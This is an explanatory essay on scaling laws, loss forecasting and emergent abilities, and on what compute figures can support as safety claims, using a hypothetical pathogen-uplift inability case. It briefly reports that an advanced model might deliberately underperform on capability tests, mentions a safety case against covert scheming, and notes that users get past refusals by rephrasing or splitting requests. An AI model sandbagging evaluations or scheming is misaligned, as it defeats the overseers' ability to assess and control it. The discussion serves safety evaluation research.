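# Scaling relations between compute and capability: what they can and cannot support as safety claims

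## What scaling relations are and what a safety claim requires

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain the formula by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Despite the name, no accepted theory guarantees that the next training run will follow the curve. But the pattern has held over a wide range. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as size, data and compute grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude.

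Developers have good reason to want such a forecast before they start training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million. Regulators care about training compute because it is one of the few facts about a model that a developer can state before the model exists, and some laws use it to decide which models carry extra duties.

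A developer cannot tell just from the amount of computation that went into a model whether it is safe, for example whether it could help someone make a weapon. Reaching a conclusion about safety takes several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence and can go wrong in its own ways.

### Compute, loss and capability

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the main training run, or pre-training, the network predicts the next token of a text over and over, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, a simple estimate is

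C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from a count by Kaplan and colleagues. Passing one token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token. The estimate omits a term that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but that term was small for the models they studied.

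A model with 500 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to train. This is a realistic amount of compute, though no longer among the largest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 405-billion-parameter Meta model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP since then.

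The shortcut works well for estimating compute. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Using it requires a choice about which parameters to include in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, whereas the later "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active part. A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. Qwen3-8B, listed in the *UberWeb* table, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It took more than five times the compute of GPT-3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

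The most direct measure of how well training has gone is the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and 1.39 if it gave that token a probability of one quarter. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of about 10.8 per token. The loss does not separately measure ability in chemistry or computer security, because it is an average over a great deal of text, most of which has no bearing on any danger.

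Researchers measure particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A downstream scaling law is a fitted formula that relates compute or loss to a benchmark score.

Developers seldom release a model straight after pre-training. Post-training is further training after the main run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent capability gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. Estimating the main run's compute as 6ND leaves out both.

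The same work defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may fail a question in one wording and answer it in another, or fail alone and succeed with a search tool. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. For most abilities, poor elicitation only makes a product look worse than it is, but for a dangerous capability it can make a hazardous model look safe.

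### Three kinds of safety claim

A scaling curve that works well for a government official deciding which models to examine may be worthless to a review board that needs to know whether the model it is reviewing is harmless. A developer's planning team may look at the same curve for a third purpose, to predict when a certain capability will arrive.

The official relies on a screening claim, which is that models above some scale deserve closer examination. This requires only that dangerous capabilities turn up mostly above the line and seldom below it. A harmless model above the line does not refute the claim, since the examination is meant to identify such models, though the developer and the examiners spend time and money on it. The worrying error is a dangerous model below the line, because it escapes examination and puts the public at risk. One such model is a miss that the claim can survive,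 but a steady supply of them would falsify it, because compute would no longer sort models by danger even roughly.

Planners need a forecasting claim that a capability will arrive at about a stated scale or date, with a stated error. Without the stated error, the forecast can't be tested. A forecast of 10^26 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, is wrong if the capability appears at 10^25, while a forecast of "around 10^26" is compatible with almost any result. If the capability comes early, developers have no safeguards ready, health agencies have no plans, and other people may be harmed as a result. If it comes late, the loss falls mainly on those who paid for the preparations, though people may also be less likely to heed the next warning. Such errors are a real possibility, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even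 while overall performance improves steadily.

The board needs an inability claim, which states that a given model cannot do a given dangerous thing. This is much stronger than either of the other claims because a single demonstration refutes it, whether by the developer's own tester or by a stranger with a better prompt a year after release. According to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a developer can show that a system has a dangerous capability simply by having it perform the relevant tasks, but showing that it lacks one requires ruling out hidden ability, including the possibility that an advanced system deliberately underperforms on the test.

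The consequences of error are also unequal. If the board accepts a false inability claim, the harm falls on the victims of an attack, who had no say in the release. If the developer cannot establish a true claim, the result is delay or unnecessary safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Their decision did not require proof that the models were dangerous.

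### Safety cases and where inability fits

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they apply. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that it is becoming more prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. The developer writes the safety case, an independent party usually reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. All three assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede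 that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four categories and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond might be judged safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible security chief vouches for its safety (deference). Inability is the natural argument for weak systems because it does not depend on control measures or on the system being trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong in practicality and in the confidence they could give, but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

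Inability claims are easy to confuse with other safety claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests. Refusal is poor evidence for a claim that broad, because a model that refuses to give instructions may still be able to give them, and users sometimes get past refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, evidence of refusal is closer to trustworthiness than to inability.

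Compute plays a smaller part in these arguments than its prominence in public debate might suggest. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, and they give that figure under scope, as part of the system's description. Their evidence for inability comes from evaluations and expert red-teaming, in which testers actively look for ways to cause harm. They use extrapolation to estimate how far later enhancements could raise the model's capabilities. Clymer and colleagues likewise suggest extrapolating from compute to capability as one way to argue that a system will remain incapable after release. Google DeepMind has made an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that it cannot cause harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026)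 describes the evidence that the model lacks the necessary abilities as evaluations on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity.

### A claim about pathogens

Suppose a developer claims that its model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, cannot give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen.

Most of the words in that sentence need defining. "Novice" might mean a member of the public or a biology student who has never worked with viruses. "Substantial help" has to mean help beyond what the person could get otherwise, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. "Cannot" has to cover every realistic way of using or altering the model, including ways that its developer did not try. The sentence also presents the compute figure as a reason for the claim, but it is one only if four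 steps hold.

1. From compute to loss. The developer must be able to say what loss a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP will reach, given the training recipe: the architecture, the data mixture and everything else about training apart from its scale.
2. From loss to benchmark score. That loss must correspond to a predictable score on a relevant test, such as a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses.
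3. From score to real ability. A low score must mean that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Clymer and colleagues put the requirement in terms of proxy tasks: a system that cannot do the proxy, even after fine-tuning for it, must also be unable to carry out the harmful strategy.
4. From the tested model to the deployed system. The result must survive whatever happens to the model afterwards. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other software, and users may add tools or further training of their own.

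The conclusion is unsupported if any step fails. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts compound. The direction of an error also matters for an inability claim, which still holds if the model does worse in practice than on the test but may be false if it does better.

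A developer who already has the finished model can skip the first two steps and test it directly, so compute adds little to the case for that model as it stands. The full chain is needed when the model does not exist yet, or when someone outside the company must judge it from little more than the compute figure.

### Predicting and explaining

One can complete every step in this chain without knowing why any of it works. A sailor with a good tide table can predict high water and know nothing about the moon. The theory of gravity explains the tide, and can also be used to work out what would happen if the moon were further away, which the table does not cover.

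Like a tide table, a scaling curve can predict results without explaining them. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formulas to observed results, and they note that some of the constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens. A causal explanation would identify which internal components of the model interact to produce, say, a correct answer about growing a virus, and how the answer changes when researchers alter one of them. A curve might forecast a benchmark score to within a point even if nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers. Researchers might also understand one mechanism in detail without knowing at what scale it will form.

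*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, including scientific understanding of the system and tests of its behaviour. In the pathogen case, a prediction would be that the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model will score below some mark on a virology test, while an explanation would identify what the model lacks that makes it fail.

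## From training compute to prediction loss

Developers have more practice with estimating a loss from 5 × 10^25 FLOP than with the other three steps in the pathogen argument. A frontier run is too expensive to attempt twice, so they need to choose the model's size and the amount of training text beforehand.

Researchers start with a series of small models that are trained with the same recipe and increase steadily in scale. They measure each model's loss on held-out text, choose a formula with a few unknown constants, and use a computer to find the constants that best fit the measurements. They then extrapolate, using the formula to predict the loss of a model far larger than any in the series.

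The usual formula is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. For example, if the loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is compute, a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so extrapolating it means extending the line.

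### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

L(N, D) = (A_N / N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D / D)^(α_D)

where the fit supplies the two A's and the two α's. With unlimited data this reduces to a power law in model size, and with an unlimited model it reduces to a power law in data. The exponents of such laws are small. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10, and point out that at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times the resources to halve the loss.

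If N and D both grow without limit, this formula gives a loss of zero. That cannot be right for ordinary text, because nobody can be certain what the next word will be. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the "Chinchilla" study, therefore added a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the added loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

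Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these constants to results from more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. They compared the logarithms of predicted and observed losses and scored each gap with the Huber loss, which penalises large misses less heavily than squaring would, so that a few failed runs have less influence on the fit. The search for the best-fitting constants can stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

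Since compute is about 6ND, the formula also shows how to divide a budget between size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their previous values. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Most of their models were also much smaller, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature at larger scales that small models would not reveal.

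To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks. By then, several developers had trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens, in line with the earlier advice. Kaplan's curves fit the training runs they were based on well, but relying on them led other developers to divide their compute poorly between model size and data.

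### One model, two sets of constants

Chinchilla's training compute was 6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.4 × 10^12 tokens), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With ten times as much compute, a developer following the equal-growth rule would train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens.

The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in the source file of their paper: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. They also refitted the formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published figure, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. From 240 runs they obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Putting both sets into the formula gives these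 losses:

| Constants | Compute (FLOP) | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.921 |
| Original | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.6934 | 0.0576 | 0.1025 | 1.854 |
| Refitted | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Refitted | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8172 | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |

Under the original constants, ten times the compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 30%, but it lowers the total loss by only 3.5% because the floor makes up most of it. For the same reason, a power law without a floor has a much smaller exponent when fitted to the same kind of data, as Succi and colleagues show.

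The refit raises Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.921 to 1.974. This is a change of less than 3%, but it corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the refitted constants, a developer needs ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach the loss that the original constants predict for Chinchilla itself. Near this scale, a 1% error in loss corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute under the refitted formula. A forecast can therefore be very accurate about loss but still badly misestimate the compute needed to reach it, and regulators who set thresholds in FLOP need the compute estimate.

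Besiroglu and colleagues trace the poor fit of the published constants to two mistakes. The first was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset because D is so large. The table avoids this error by using the unrounded values. The second mistake, which does affect the table, was in the software. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit. The same mistake made their reported uncertainty far too small. They gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

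The advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data still holds. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their original fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and also found the guidance robust. A developer can therefore choose the right ratio of tokens to parameters while being unsure what loss the model will reach.

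### Predictions made before the run finished

Predicting the loss of an unfinished run is harder than fitting a curve to finished ones. The best-known prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted its final loss with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the loss floor. OpenAI had fitted the formula to models trained by the same method with "at most 10,000x less compute", which presumably means that the largest of them used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

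OpenAI states that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no error figure. It also withholds GPT-4's size, data and training compute, so outsiders can look at the graph but cannot repeat the calculation. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which the company used because it was a large, convenient body of text outside the training data. The method may work less well for other kinds of text.

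Researchers can check more of the work on Delphi, an open suite of models from 2026. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team registered a forecast in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP and came within 0.2% of its final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run. That is the developers' own account, but *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the same suite, using 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict seven larger ones. The Delphi team's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, as in the table above.) A standard Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 nats. The text and tokens differ, so the comparison is rough, but an error of 0.149 nats is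 more than twice that gain.

The best method in that comparison used a general-purpose statistical model to correct the Chinchilla curve. Its errors were 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23, so even this method was much less accurate at the largest compute budget. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses the Delphi ladder and reports that the fit from compute to loss became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were held out.

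Predictions unavoidably lose some accuracy the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more with distance, and that having to estimate the floor adds to this uncertainty. If a fit is correct at the top of the ladder but its exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted loss above the floor will be wrong by about 5% at ten times the compute, 12% at 300 times and 20% at 10,000 times.

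A more awkward problem is that many curves can fit the same ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four ladders of real models, including Delphi's and the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method. They then looked for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute on the ladder, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder, 146 on another, and between those values on the remaining two.

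Part of that disagreement comes from poor searching, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. A better search would narrow the range but not necessarily eliminate it. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible that still differed by a factor of 75. These factors are so large partly because the curves are nearly flat at that distance, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. Even so, a developer who publishes a single curve omits the most useful information the ladder could provide, which is how many other curves it allows. Delphi's accurate forecast suggests that its team chose well, but it doesn't show that the small runs ruled out other curves.

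The choice of formula also matters, particularly when there are few runs to fit. *Skaling* (2026) uses a version in which the penalties for size and data interact instead of adding up. In its most distant test on Farseer, a published collection of training runs, Chinchilla's formula had an error of 2.5% and the new one 2.3% when both were fitted to the full grid of runs. When they were fitted to an L-shaped subset, the errors were 9.8% for Chinchilla's formula and 1.6% for the new one.

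The regularity is nonetheless real, and it also appears outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the losses of five later models, with up to 113 times the compute, to within 0.7%. The evidence outsiders can check supports forecasts across about two orders of magnitude of compute when teams keep their training recipe fixed and choose their formula carefully. OpenAI's claim of four orders of magnitude may well be true, but OpenAI did not publish the numbers others would need to rely on it.

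### Why the loss might follow a power law

With a good theory, developers could predict when the curve will bend. The several candidate theories start from different assumptions about what a network does.

One argument, which Succi and colleagues credit to the physicists Sharma and Kaplan, starts from the shape of the data. A language model represents each piece of text as a point described by thousands of numbers. Real text occupies only a small part of that space, near a surface, or manifold, on which a point can vary in only d independent directions.

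1. Think of the network as dividing the manifold into N small cells, with more parameters allowing more cells. Each cell then has a width of about N^(-1/d).
2. Within each cell, the network approximates the true answer by a flat, sloping surface. If the true answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to the square of the cell's width.
3. If the loss is the square of that error, it is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(-4/d).

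The result is a power law with exponent 4/d. The exponent is small when d is large because covering more dimensions takes many more cells. Halving the width of every cell requires four times as many cells in two dimensions, but 2^100 times as many in 100 dimensions. Succi and colleagues estimate that d is around 100 for modern chatbots, which gives an exponent of 0.04. They call the argument a toy theory. The exponent would be even smaller for data that vary less smoothly.

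Another idea is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference were the main source of error, doubling the network's width would halve the loss above the floor, so the loss above the floor would again follow a power law.

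Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the account most directly relevant to safety. They suppose that networks learn in discrete chunks, or "quanta", such as a fact or a rule of grammar. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes their hypotheses: networks learn quanta that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often each quantum is needed to predict text falls as a power law with its rank in usefulness.

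Simple arithmetic shows how a smooth curve follows. Suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that skill k, the kth most used, is required by a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of tokens. Skill 1 then covers half of all tokens, skill 2 a sixth and skill 3 a twelfth. For large k the fraction is close to 1/k^2, a power law. Suppose also that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that lacking it adds a fixed penalty to the loss on every token that requires it.

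The fraction for skill k can be written as 1/k − 1/(k+1). For a network that has learned the first n skills, the tokens it still gets wrong therefore make up

(1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2)) + (1/(n+2) − 1/(n+3)) + ... = 1/(n+1)

because every term after the first cancels. With 9 skills the network pays the penalty on a tenth of tokens, with 99 skills on a hundredth, and with 999 on a thousandth. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size, ten times the size cuts the loss above the floor by a factor of almost exactly ten. Frequencies that fall more slowly down the list give smaller exponents. In general, frequencies proportional to 1/k^(1+α) give a loss above the floor proportional to 1/n^α.

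In this example, the network acquires each skill all at once, yet its average loss declines smoothly. About one token in a million requires skill 1,000. When the network acquires that skill, the average loss falls by about a millionth of the penalty, which is far too little to see on a loss curve. But on a test of that skill alone, the network goes from failing every time to succeeding every time. So an individual ability, including a dangerous one, can appear suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly and is predicted perfectly. The arithmetic doesn't show where any real ability falls on the list, so a developer who knows how many skills the next model will add still doesn't know which ones.

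It is uncertain how closely real networks match this picture. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets. For a large language model, they sorted the model's behaviour into skills automatically and found only tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the required power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a broader model that includes the manifold and quantization accounts as special cases, and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not one after another. If so, individual abilities would emerge with more warning than the example implies. A loss curve cannot show which version is right, because both predict the same smooth decline.

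### What a developer can claim from this step

The developer in the pathogen example could forecast the loss of its 5 × 10^25 FLOP run reasonably well. To extrapolate by no larger a factor than the Delphi team did, it would need trial runs of up to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more compute than Delphi's biggest model used, but a company that can pay for the full run could easily afford it. The developer could then state an expected loss and a margin of error, preferably one that covers all the curves that fit its trial runs.

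The forecast would cover only average loss, and only for one training recipe and one distribution of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that changes in optimisation or data can alter the curve itself, so a developer that switches to a better data mixture halfway through needs a new ladder of smaller training runs.

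## From loss to benchmark scores

The second step in the pathogen argument predicts a score on a relevant test from the forecast loss, and researchers have had much less success with it than with the first. Loss is averaged over single tokens, while a benchmark usually measures only whether the whole answer is right. A smooth improvement in loss can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, or no change at all.

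### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply. The scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

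A flat curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. PaLM beat chance, so more compute was enough.

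*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps have a simpler cause, the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token matches. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p^20 equals e^(−20 × loss).

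| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per answer token | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens, but the model still fails about seven times out of eight. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the model's score. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.70 gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to have no ability.

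Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule could explain apparent jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the same outputs but counted the number of wrong tokens, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules. The rescored arithmetic results are better evidence, because only the scoring changed.

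Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could make gradual progress look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

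The formula p^20 also requires token errors to be independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true. Imagine a model that gets every token right on 80% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest. Its per-token accuracy is 0.80, but it gets 80% of its answers fully right, not the 1% the formula gives. Per-token accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the score. In the theoretical preprint *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the rate at which errors build up over a long answer depends on how strongly its tokens depend on one another, which varies by task.

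Schaeffer went too far when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the result could perhaps end the worry about ever larger models with unpredictable abilities. Someone who wants a working program, or a laboratory procedure without a fatal mistake, needs every step to be right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. In the table, a model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.90 to 0.99 goes from succeeding one time in eight to four times in five. That jump is real for anyone who relies on the model or might be harmed by it. The metric argument does suggest a way to predict the jump, by tracking the loss on the answers themselves in small models. Forecasting average loss over ordinary text will not predict it.

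### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that remain under a more gradual scoring rule, so scoring rules don't cause every jump. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 datasets against their loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese), every model scored about as well as guessing until its loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then began to improve.

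Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exams with two continuous measures. One, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, showed the same threshold. The other, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for each of the others), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but the improvement didn't require any knowledge of the subject. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75^2 + 3 × 0.25^2 = 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. It can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. The models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until their loss crossed the threshold.

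A developer who knew such a threshold could forecast when its next model would cross it. But the value of 2.2 applies only to one tokeniser and one body of text. Du and colleagues found it by training models with losses above and below it, and the flat scores above 2.2 did not indicate where the threshold was. The continuous measures covered only the exams, so the jump in mathematics may still be an effect of the scoring method.

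Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue instead that some of the apparent effect of scale is luck. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data, and researchers usually train only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers, each with a different seed, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer numbers well and others failing. Successful runs first appeared quite abruptly at a minimum size. Their share then grew gradually with size, and most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger. A researcher with one model at each size would see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

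The clusters remained when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. To test a more realistic case with little compute, they randomised the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times. Some runs failed to learn the multiple-choice format and scored close to zero, while others did at least as well as guessing. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into clusters, but the overall training loss did not. With a model three times the size, every run did about as well as guessing or better.

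These experiments used toy tasks and small, partly retrained models, and the split on MMLU largely reflected the format of the answers, so they don't show how much the random seed matters in a frontier run. But a developer that can afford only one such run can't find out, even from the loss. If an ability does depend on the seed, forecasters can at most predict the probability that the next model will have it.

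Other evidence points to some real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, and the quantization model predicts jumps in individual skills even when average loss is smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. On the most reasonable reading, scoring rules produce many of the published jumps, probably most of those in arithmetic, and others are changes in what the models can do.

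### How a multiple-choice score loses its link to compute

Scores on multiple-choice questions are also hard to predict, even though the answers are too short for errors to build up. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by tracing each question's score through the calculations that produce it.

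1. Log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. It is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. Probability. Taking the exponential removes the logarithm.
3. Probability among the listed choices. The probability of the correct answer, divided by the total probability of all the listed answers, gives its share.
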